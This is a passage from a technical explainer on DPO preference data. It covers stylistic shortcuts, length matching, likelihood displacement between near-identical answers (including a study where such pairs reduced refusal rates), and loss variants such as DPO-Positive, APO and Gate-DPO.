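Such a rapid drop doesn't require a large change in how the policy writes. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a margin of about 3, or 30 log-probability units when $\beta$ is 0.1. If both answers have 150 tokens, the policy can reach this margin by making each token of the chosen answer about 10 percent more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 10 percent less probable. A consistent style difference between two models allows many such small changes at once.

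Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so it can only use fairly simple differences. For the GPT-4o pairs, its scores clustered near 1 for chosen answers and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores for the policy's own answers overlapped much more.

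They then compared the classifier's loss with the attack success rate across all the policies and datasets. The safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Pairs very hard to separate produced less safe models, perhaps because the two answers hardly differed in safety or had inconsistent labels.

Pairs that are easy to separate can still teach the right thing. If every chosen answer refused a harmful request and every rejected answer complied, a linear classifier could separate them perfectly using exactly the difference the pairs should teach. The combination of a near-zero loss and a high attack success rate is what points to a shortcut here.

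The labels may also be a cause. In the direct pairings, the policy's answer was always labelled as rejected, even when it was a good refusal. A reward model labelled the pairs made from the policy's own answers, so the two setups differ in both who wrote the answers and how they were labelled. The pools give a fairer comparison because a reward model labelled them too. In that comparison, the policy's own answers have a smaller advantage, 8 points over the larger pool.

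Even that advantage depends on the measure. Wang, Chen and colleagues also report a keyword-based success rate, which checks for stock refusal phrases instead of using GPT-4o's ratings. By this measure, the pool of eleven models did as well as the policy's own answers for Llama 3.1 and better for the other five models. The pool's rate averaged 36 percent, against 54 percent for the policy's own answers. The direct pairings still had the highest averages, from 77 to 86 percent.

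With only 100 test prompts, the sampling error of a rate near 50 percent is about 5 points, so several of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The main measure relies on a single judge, and no policy had more than 8 billion parameters. The reported rates don't include the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the direct pairings made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer. The experiment is strong evidence against using these direct pairings for safety training of small models, but weaker evidence that a model should learn only from its own answers.

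### Close pairs that teach comments

Pairs with similar text offer fewer possible shortcuts, but the remaining difference can still be trivial. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found this in Code-Preference-Pairs, a synthetic dataset of more than 55,000 pairs of programs. The chosen programs are meant to work and include comments that explain the code. The rejected versions have deliberately inserted bugs and no comments pointing them out.

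In some pairs, however, the two programs do the same thing and only the comments differ. A pair of this kind could look like this:

- **Prompt:** Write a line that calculates the total cost.
- **Chosen answer:** `total = price * quantity  # unit price times number of items`
- **Rejected answer:** `total = price * quantity`

Suppose two code answers are equally correct and nearly identical, except that the chosen one includes a comment. The label can then only teach the policy to add a comment. Putting a real bug in the rejected answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If that answer also used `+` instead of `*`, the pair would differ in one token that affects correctness and several that make up the comment. Learning either difference would lower the loss, and the comment would offer more tokens whose probabilities could change.

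Djuhera and colleagues used DPO to train two fine-tuned models on the whole dataset and tested them on HumanEval, which runs the programs a model writes.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming | 57.9 → 70.7 | 72.7 → 84.5 |
| HumanEval+, stricter tests | 43.3 → 50.6 | 55.9 → 65.5 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 72.5 → 69.9 | 68.1 → 71.1 |
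| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 55.0 → 45.1 | 59.2 → 59.6 |

Adding comments doesn't make a broken program pass its tests, so the models must have learned more than a commenting habit. The dataset as a whole teaches programming well despite these pairs. Djuhera and colleagues didn't count the comments in the models' output or retrain without the comment-only pairs, so we don't know how much those pairs affect the result. Llama's lower ARC score could come from training on nothing but code.

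### Matching the length of the answers

Developers can remove a known shortcut by making it equally common in chosen and rejected answers. For length, they can discard pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, or select pairs so that chosen and rejected answers have the same average length.

The evidence for length matching is mixed. In the KnowPO experiments, standardising the format and length of the answers made a model much more likely to follow a relevant document. In *More is Less*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, length matching hardly helped. Training on pairs in which the dataset's answer was chosen over the policy's gave an attack success rate of 51 percent, and matching the average lengths lowered it to 49 percent. Removing list symbols and other formatting raised it to 60 percent, and keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53 percent. None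 of these changes is clearly larger than the sampling error.

They removed one cue at a time, so the policy could have relied on the others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar problem in a hiring model that had learned from past decisions to use gender. Removing the applicants' names didn't help, because the model could infer gender from details such as the name of a women's college.

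Even when chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, the answers within a pair can differ in length. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches text data for surface patterns that predict the label, found that word-count differences still predicted which answer was rejected in a subset built to be length-neutral. Checking only length would also miss phrases that predict the label. In a mathematics subset, answers containing "let me help you solve this step by step" had almost 23 times the odds of being chosen as answers without it.

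Some developers change the loss instead of the data. Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log-probability change by its number of tokens:

$$m_{\mathrm{norm}}=\beta\left(\frac{1}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{1}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

With the normalised loss, a long answer can't produce a large margin just by adding up small changes over many tokens, but the policy can still lower the loss by stopping later. In the Moon example, suppose the chosen answer has 40 tokens and the rejected one 10, and the chance of stopping after one sentence falls to 1 percent. With $\beta$ at 5, the value Djuhera and colleagues used for most of their models with this loss, the margin is 5 × (0.68/40 + 3.91/10), or about 2.0. The loss falls to about 0.12, again without any change in the explanation.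 Curci and colleagues used the normalised loss throughout, and their two-model pairs still did poorly.

### Using one writer or many

When one model writes both answers, the writer's habits no longer reveal the label. In the formula for guessing the label, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are equal before the answers are ranked, so the guess is right half the time. The low attack success rates for the policy's own answers are the best evidence for using one model to write both, though the reservations about labels and measures still apply.

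Ranking answers with a reward model can reintroduce style as a shortcut if the reward model gives higher scores to long answers or polite openings. Using a single model to write the answers limits the quality of the chosen ones. In several experiments, pairs from stronger models have improved the trained model's general ability.

Using many writers also weakens the link between a writer's habits and the preference label, because the same habit appears in some chosen answers and some rejected ones. Curci and colleagues tested this without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores. For each prompt, they drew two models from different tiers and used the higher-tier model's answer as the chosen one. The table shows the average change in benchmark scores after DPO.

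| Policy | Average of two-model datasets | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four policies improved more with nine models, but all the gains were small and well below those from the original judged data. Stronger models still wrote the chosen answers more often, so any habit they share would still predict the label. The result is compatible with *More is Less*, where mixed pools also did better than a fixed pairing but worse than a single writer on the main measure.

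### Rebalancing the pairs

Developers can also add or keep more pairs in which the shortcut gives the wrong label, such as pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one. Balancing the existing pairs can mean discarding a lot of data. In 10,000 pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, about 8,170 would have a longer chosen answer, so keeping equal numbers of pairs with longer and shorter chosen answers would leave at most about 3,660.

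The number of such examples a model needs depends on the shortcut. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) varied their share in the training data of question-answering models. When a shortcut was easy to learn, the models needed a smaller share to do equally well with and without it. For harder-to-learn shortcuts, changing the share wasn't enough. If preference training works the same way, rebalancing should work better for length than for subtle differences in phrasing, which are also harder for a developer to find.

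## Why can training on near-identical answers make the good answer less likely?

Similar answers offer fewer shortcuts, but the more two answers have in common, the more an update that lowers the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen one's. Both probabilities can fall while the DPO margin grows, as in outcome B of the worked example in the first section. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". The lost probability goes to other answers, and whether that does harm depends on which ones.

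### How one update moves both answers

Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $g_c-g_r$. For a small step, the change in an answer's log-probability is the dot product of its own gradient with this movement:

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\approx C\big(g_c\cdot g_r-\|g_r\|^2\big)$$

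$C$ is positive and equals the step size times $\beta$ times the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$. The squared lengths measure the effect of each answer's own update, and the dot product $g_c\cdot g_r$ measures how much updating one answer changes the other's probability. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this dependence gradient entanglement.

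The next table applies the formulas to a model with only two parameters, with changes in units of $C$.

| $g_c$ | $g_r$ | Overlap | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, −3) | 0 | +10 | −10 | +20 |
| (3, 1) | (4, 1) | 13 | −3 | −4 | +1 |
| (4, 1) | (3, 1) | 13 | +4 | +3 | +1 |

When the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers have a dot product of zero, training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the chosen answer's gradient is (3, 1) and the rejected answer's is (4, 1), the gradients point in almost the same direction and both answers become less likely. Swapping the two gradients makes both answers more likely, which is a problem if the rejected answer is dangerous. The chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if the dot product is smaller than the squared length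 of each gradient.

The gap widens in every row because its change is $C\|g_c-g_r\|^2$, which is never negative. So you can't tell from a growing gap whether the chosen answer is losing probability. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can approach zero even while both probabilities fall to zero. Similar gradients also make the gap grow slowly. If its gradients stayed constant, the pair in the second row would need twenty steps to widen the gap by 20, and its chosen answer would lose 60 units in the process.

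Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the larger gradient, which makes both answers' probabilities more likely to fall. Training can contribute to this imbalance. A token that the model predicts with near certainty has a gradient close to zero, while an improbable token has a large one, so the rejected answer's gradient tends to grow as its probability falls. *InfoPO* (2025) describes this gradient as becoming extremely large, because its formula divides by a probability near zero. But the numerator shrinks as well, and for a single token the norm of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, which limits the imbalance.

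### How shared words cause the fall

Consider a pair that differs in one word:

- **Prompt:** How long is a leap year?
- **Chosen answer:** A leap year has 366 days, according to the calendar we use today.
- **Rejected answer:** A leap year has 364 days, according to the calendar we use today.

Before the number, both answers have the same words in the same context, so raising the words' probability for one answer and lowering it for the other cancels out. At the number, the update makes "366" more probable and "364" less probable, as intended. After the number, the words are the same but their contexts differ slightly. The update makes "days" more probable after "366" and less probable after "364", and because the contexts are so alike, each change affects the other.

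In a simplified model, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove that the net effect is to lower the probability of these shared words. They assume that the model predicts the ending at least as well after the right number as after the wrong one, which makes the ending's gradient larger in the rejected answer. The chosen answer as a whole becomes less probable if the drop in the ending's probability outweighs the rise in the number's. A longer shared ending makes that drop larger.

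To test this effect, researchers trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answers were "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more probable. With "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", the correct answer became less probable, and adding "based on my judgement" to both made it fall further. The gradients for the words that differed pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were very similar.

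These results support the explanation, with one reservation. In both sets with shared endings, the measured gradients still met the condition for the chosen answer's likelihood to rise, yet it fell. The researchers suspect that the small-step approximation is too rough here. The formula seems more reliable for predicting which pairs will be worse affected than for predicting whether a particular answer's likelihood will rise or fall.

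### When "Yes" gains from "No" over "Never"

Razin and colleagues found displacement even when the answers were one token long. They used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies. They then ran DPO in ten separate runs, each on a single different prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred reply's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

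| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token (%) | Similar tokens that gained | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96 → 27 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85 → 1 | A variant of "no" | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99 → 77 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65 → 44 | Variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
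| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99 → 3 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98 → 39 | Variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants differ only in capital letters or a leading space, so Llama's fall from 99 to 3 percent was harmless because its output still expressed agreement. OLMo's fall from 85 to 1 percent did cause harm, since much of the probability went to the opposite answer.

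The explanation involves the vectors a model uses to score tokens. A model turns the prompt into a hidden state, a list of numbers, and scores each token by the dot product of this state with the token's own output vector $W$. Preference training moves the hidden state towards $W_c-W_r$. Apart from an amount that is the same for every token, the log-probability of a token $z$ then changes in proportion to

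$$W_z\cdot(W_c-W_r)$$

Suppose the first number in each vector measures how strongly a word expresses denial. "No" has the vector (3, 1), "Never" has (4, 1) and "Yes" has (−3, 1). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, 0), and the dot product of this difference with each word's vector is −3 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". Because "Never" is the stronger denial, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes it away from denial and towards "Yes".

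This is consistent with the GPT-2 result and with a proof by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues that one-token pairs behave as intended. Their proof assumes that only the model's last layer changes. Razin and colleagues also let the hidden state change, as it does in ordinary training, and this change makes similar output vectors matter.

### When displacement is harmless

Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so losing some of it to an equally good paraphrase does no harm. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They suspect it is often benign in general instruction training, since DPO frequently improves benchmark results there. A fall in the chosen answer's probability can even be desirable if the policy usually writes something better. A fall can do more harm when the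 chosen answer is a verified proof or a working program.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small model, on Anthropic's dialogues and measured how the log-probabilities of different answers changed. On average, log-probability fell by 11.9 for the chosen answers, 26.4 for the rejected answers and 27.6 for unrelated answers. It rose by 5.9 for the outputs that were already most probable. Ren and Sutherland had earlier named this concentration of probability the squeezing effect.

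Training that lowers one token's probability can also lower another's. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and a step of size 1 on their scores lowers the log-probability of the third. The probabilities become about 95.6, 4.3 and 0.2 percent, so the second token loses more than half its probability even though the update targeted only the third. If the second token is the chosen one in the same context, the part of the DPO update that raises the chosen answer's probability offsets this loss. In longer answers the contexts diverge, so that part may not fully offset the loss.

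Developers can easily record the chosen answer's log-probability during training, and a fall in it is a useful warning. The log-probability alone can't show whether the fall is harmful, so developers also have to look at what the model now writes.

### Measuring closeness inside the model

Text distance is the obvious way to find pairs at risk. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) linked the falling probability of chosen answers to datasets whose pairs have a small edit distance, as Yuan, Zeng and colleagues recount. Razin and colleagues propose a measure based on the model's hidden states instead, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

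$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\|H_c\|^2,\qquad H_c=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|}h(x,y_{c,<k}),\quad H_r=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_r|}h(x,y_{r,<k})$$

Here $h(x,y_{<k})$ is the hidden state after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of an answer, and $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of these states over the chosen and rejected answers. The score has the same form as the fall in the chosen answer's log-probability, $g_c\cdot g_r-\|g_c\|^2$, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall. If $H_c$ is (3, 1), an $H_r$ of (4, 1) gives a score of 3, and an $H_r$ of (1, −3) gives −10. Developers can compute the score without any training by running the model once over the dataset.

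To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. In all three models they tried, groups with higher scores always had larger falls in the probability of the chosen answers. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen answers became more probable. Edit distance did not predict the falls, and the chosen answers became more probable in almost every group selected by it.

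This is strong evidence that edit distance is a poor general guide, but it doesn't refute *Smaug*. UltraFeedback's answers come from different models, and the two in a pair usually share few words, so we can't infer much about deliberate one-word edits from ranking them.

CHES also depends on answer length. Hidden states of different answers usually have a positive dot product, so a long rejected answer raises the score. Filtering by the raw score would favour pairs with longer chosen answers and could teach the model to write more. The researchers therefore filter with a version that corrects for length.

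### Refusals that teach a model to comply

The "No" and "Never" problem also appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and had each write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If a pair had one of each, the refusal was always the preferred answer. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model's scores determined which was preferred.

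In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Although the models were trained only to refuse, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent after DPO and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

Pairs of two refusals, or of two non-refusals, tended to have high CHES scores. Training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented this drop and made the models refuse more than before. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but keeping more than that lowered the refusal rate again.

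Adding a term to the DPO loss that rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer also prevented the fall, though filtering raised the refusal rate more. Training on another dataset, with more varied answers and human labels, caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals. The near-identical pairs therefore caused the problem, rather than safety training with DPO in general.

In *More is Less*, by contrast, small models became safest when they trained on their own answers. A reward model picked the best and worst of several answers to form each pair, so the two probably differed more clearly in safety than two random samples from a model that usually refuses. Whether a pair is useful therefore depends on more than whether it is on-policy.

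### Penalties that protect the chosen answer

Filtering removes risky pairs, while other remedies keep them and change the loss. DPO-Positive, the method from *Smaug*, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(m-\lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

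The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the chosen answer's probability has stayed the same or risen, the maximum is 0 and the loss is the same as in DPO.

The likelihood term from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$, is simpler and applies throughout training, even when the chosen answer's probability hasn't fallen.

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, specifies the intended direction for each answer. It uses the two parts of the DPO margin separately, with $r_c=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}$ and $r_r$ defined in the same way for the rejected answer. Its two main versions are

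$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(r_c)+\sigma(r_r)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(r_c)-\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

APO-zero favours raising the probability of the chosen answer, while APO-down favours lowering the probability of both answers, with a larger fall for the rejected one. The next table gives each loss for outcomes A and B of the worked example, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

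| Loss | A: chosen +4, rejected −10 | B: chosen −5, rejected −19 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.22 | 1.39 |
| DPO with likelihood term, $\alpha=0.05$ | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| APO-zero | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| APO-down | −0.20 | −0.42 |

APO-down makes sense when the chosen answers are worse than what the policy already writes, so preventing displacement is not always the right aim. About 80 percent of UltraFeedback's chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With UltraFeedback's pairs, APO-down raised Llama's best score on the June version of MixEval-Hard by 2.70 points, more than DPO or APO-zero did. With CLAIR's revisions, which are usually better than Llama's own answers, APO-down lowered the best score by 1.05 points, while APO-zero gave the large gain reported earlier.

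Adding a loss term for the chosen answer can keep that answer from becoming less likely. When Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, whereas DPO-Positive and three other losses with such a term raised the probability of the chosen one.

### Why a new loss can't fully separate two similar answers

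These losses change only the weights on the gradients $g_c$ and $g_r$, not the gradients themselves. In the pair with gradients (3, 1) and (4, 1), doubling the weight of the chosen answer would raise its log-probability by 7, but it would also raise the rejected answer's by 9, so the gap between them would shrink.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out which weights avoid both problems. If $d_c$ and $d_r$ are the weights of the two gradients and the overlap is positive, the chosen answer holds or gains probability and the rejected one holds or loses it when

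$$\frac{g_c\cdot g_r}{\|g_c\|^2}\ \le\ \frac{d_c}{d_r}\ \le\ \frac{\|g_r\|^2}{g_c\cdot g_r}$$

This range is called the disentanglement band. DPO always has a ratio of 1. If the gradients are (3, 1) for the good answer and (3, −2) for the bad one, the band runs from 0.70 to 1.86, so DPO makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely. If the gradients are (3, 1) and (4, 1), the band runs only from 1.300 to 1.308, and almost any loss will have a ratio outside it.

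APO-zero doesn't guarantee a ratio inside the band either. At the start of training, $r_c$ and $r_r$ are both 0, so APO-zero's two weights are equal and its first step has the same direction as DPO's. The rejected answer's weight shrinks later, as that answer's probability moves further from its starting value.

Chen, Wu and colleagues propose reward calibration, which adjusts the weights during training to keep the ratio near $\|g_r\|/\|g_c\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues had earlier suggested dividing each gradient by its length, which gives the same balance. To save computation, reward calibration estimates the lengths from the last trainable layer and averages them over recent steps. For the pair with gradients (3, 1) and (4, 1), the changes would be about +0.03 and −0.04 instead of −3 and −4. The good answer now becomes more likely and the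 bad one less likely, but the model barely learns from the pair.

Calibration produced large benchmark gains only where training without it had gone badly. With Mistral-7B, it raised the average score after DPO from 24.3 to 36.4 on six tests. But five other losses already reached about 36 without calibration, and adding it changed their averages by at most 0.4 points. Oddly, the uncalibrated DPO model scored 22.7 percent on ARC, roughly what guessing would achieve, but 37.6 on GSM8K, almost the same as the calibrated model's 38.2. With Qwen2.5-7B, calibration improved the DPO average by only 0.5 points. Calibration seems to protect against unstable training, but there is only weak evidence that it helps when training is going well.

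### Easing the pressure on improbable answers

Mouiche and Bahi take a different approach, reducing the push against a rejected answer once it has become improbable. Their loss, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected part of the margin by a number $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r_c-g\,r_r)\big],\qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

$s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the rejected answer's tokens. When $s$ is 0.30, $g$ is almost 1 and the loss behaves like DPO. When $s$ is 0.10, $g$ is 0.5. When $s$ is 0.02, $g$ is about 0.02, so training consists almost entirely of raising the chosen answer's probability. The gate also slows the growth of the margin, which keeps the chosen answer's gradient weight higher for longer.

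With Pythia-410M, the chosen answers fell by 11.9 units without the gate but rose by 1.2 with it. The gate also reduced the drop in unrelated answers from 27.6 units to 1.4, though the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew by 8.5 units instead of 14.5. With the gate, the chosen answers gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The size of the drop under plain DPO varied widely, and with LLaMA-7B on the same dialogues, the chosen answers fell by only 0.06 units.

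The evidence that the gated models give better answers is weaker. Two GPT judges preferred them in 52 to 69 percent of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts, which implies a sampling error of about 9 points. With Pythia-410M, an older loss called Cal-DPO also made the chosen answers more likely, by 1.0 unit, without any gate.

Neither this gate nor a second version based on the least probable tenth of the tokens seems well suited to near-identical pairs. Suppose a rejected answer has 99 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and one wrong number with a probability of 0.001. The geometric mean is still 0.84, so the gate stays open and DPO keeps lowering the rejected answer's probability. The second version would also miss a single improbable token in a hundred. Mouiche and Bahi tested the gate on ordinary preference data, so its performance on deliberate small edits is still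 unknown.

### Why small edits can still work

Training on CLAIR's minimal revisions improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even though training on similar answers can in theory make the good answer less likely. One reason is that these revisions usually change far more than one word, and correcting several passages creates useful differences at many points instead of just one. Using APO-zero instead of plain DPO also helped.

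D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of held-out CLAIR pairs. The margin grew, but the policy still assigned a higher probability to its original answer than to the revision. Training therefore only had to move the model towards better answers in general to produce the gains on MixEval-Hard, without making the exact text of the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one.

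DPO alone can also work with very similar answers, as it did with the templated pairs in *Context-DPO*. When the answer is a name, many phrasings are equally good, so probability that leaves the chosen text can go to another sentence with the same name. Displacement is much more dangerous when the chosen answer is a refusal, because the main alternative is compliance. A tool call has few acceptable variants, which may help explain why DPO failed on the tool-call pairs with errors of only a few tokens.

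The position of the edit also matters. If two answers differ only at the end, no shared words follow the difference. A calculation error that carries through to the final result leaves less shared text than a wrong digit that doesn't affect the rest of the answer. Developers who need one-word edits in the middle of an answer could leave the shared words out of the comparison. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues outline a loss that does this. The model learns a mask to select the tokens that matter, and a penalty keeps the number of selected tokens small.

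## Which matters more: the chosen answer, the rejected answer or the gap?

The chosen and rejected answers have equal weight in a DPO update, but improving the chosen answer and worsening the rejected one don't necessarily help the trained model equally. The quality gap depends on both answers, so only two of the three can vary independently. For example, widening the gap with the same chosen answers requires worse rejected answers, while improving the chosen answers with the same gap requires better rejected ones.

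Two papers seem to disagree about whether the chosen or the rejected answers matter more. Pan, Cai and colleagues conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the chosen answers largely determine the result and that the rejected ones have a limited effect. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the chosen answers fixed and found that the source of the rejected answers could determine whether DPO helped at all.

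### The policy that minimises the loss

Pan and colleagues derive the policy that DPO would produce if it minimised its loss exactly. Let $\pi_c(y\mid x)$ be how often $y$ appears among the chosen answers to a prompt, and $\pi_r(y\mid x)$ how often it appears among the rejected ones. Then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

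The table works this out for a prompt with three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of chosen answers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of rejected answers | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chosen share divided by rejected share | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Policy with $\beta=1$ | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Policy with $\beta=0.5$ | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
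| Policy with $\beta=0.1$ | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | almost 0 |

When $\beta$ is 1, multiplying the ratios by the reference probabilities gives 1.5, 0.3 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives the policy. When $\beta$ is 0.1, each ratio is raised to the power of 10, so A's ratio of 3 becomes about 59,000 and the policy almost always writes A. SPIN's formula is the special case where the reference model writes the rejected answers. *RLVF* (2024) shows that in this case, the policy matches the distribution of chosen answers when $\beta$ is 1.

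The general formula follows from how often each answer is chosen over the others. A is chosen over C in 30 percent of pairs (0.6 × 0.5) and C over A in 2 percent (0.1 × 0.2), so the odds of A against C in the data are 15 to 1. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) shows that exact minimisation multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by the data's odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. The reference model's odds of A against C are 2.5 to 1, so when $\beta$ is 1 they become 37.5 to 1, which matches the table.

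Multiplying the shares in this way assumes that the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent. Pairs made by editing break this assumption, because each chosen answer is paired only with its own edited version. The derivation also assumes that training can adjust every probability freely. In a real dataset, most long answers appear once and on one side only, which makes the ratio infinite or zero. As with SPIN, training stops well short of the optimum, and its effect on new answers depends on how the network generalises.

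### What the formula leaves open

Pan and colleagues use the formula to argue that rejected answers often matter little. For example, suppose answer C stands for two bad answers that are as common as each other, both in the reference model and among the chosen answers. If the rejected answers switch from mostly one of these to mostly the other, the policy still writes A about 81 percent of the time.

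But the formula treats the two sides symmetrically, so it doesn't make the chosen answers more important in general. The next table shows the effect of replacing one side at a time with answers from the reference model, with $\beta$ set to 1.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Probability of A after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the reference model's | Worse than the reference model's | 0.82 |
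| Better than the reference model's | From the reference model | 0.60 |
| From the reference model | Worse than the reference model's | 0.77 |

Here the bad rejected answers do more than the good chosen ones. *Differential Information Distribution* covers the case in the last row. If the chosen answers come from the reference model, then for any target policy $\pi^*$ and any $\beta$ exactly one distribution of rejected answers leads there:

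$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

In principle, then, rejected answers alone can determine what the policy learns. Pan and colleagues also think it is unreasonable to expect a policy to become much better than its chosen answers. In the example, however, A makes up only 60 percent of the chosen answers, and the policy produces it 82 percent of the time.

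*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer can dominate the optimisation, because a logarithm changes more when a probability falls than when it rises by the same amount. Raising a probability from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.41 to its logarithm, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 subtracts 0.69. This explains why lowering the rejected answer's probability can account for most of the drop in the loss. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers, so experiments are needed to show whether chosen answers matter more in practice.

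### Why fresh rejected answers make DPO resemble fine-tuning

In one version of online DPO, the chosen answers stay fixed while the current policy writes a new rejected answer at every step. Pan and colleagues show that this is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The reason is a standard identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

Suppose a policy writes one answer 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, and a single parameter shifts probability from the rarer answer to the more common one. Increasing the parameter raises the log-probability of the common answer at a rate of 0.3 and lowers that of the rare one at a rate of 0.7. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the effect is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If the rejected answers are the policy's own samples, lowering their probability therefore doesn't push the policy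 in any direction on average, and only the chosen answers' part of the update remains.

The cancellation requires every pair to have the same gradient weight. The weights stay close to their shared starting value while the margins are small, which is more likely with a small $\beta$. The largest correction then acts as a penalty on divergence from the reference model:

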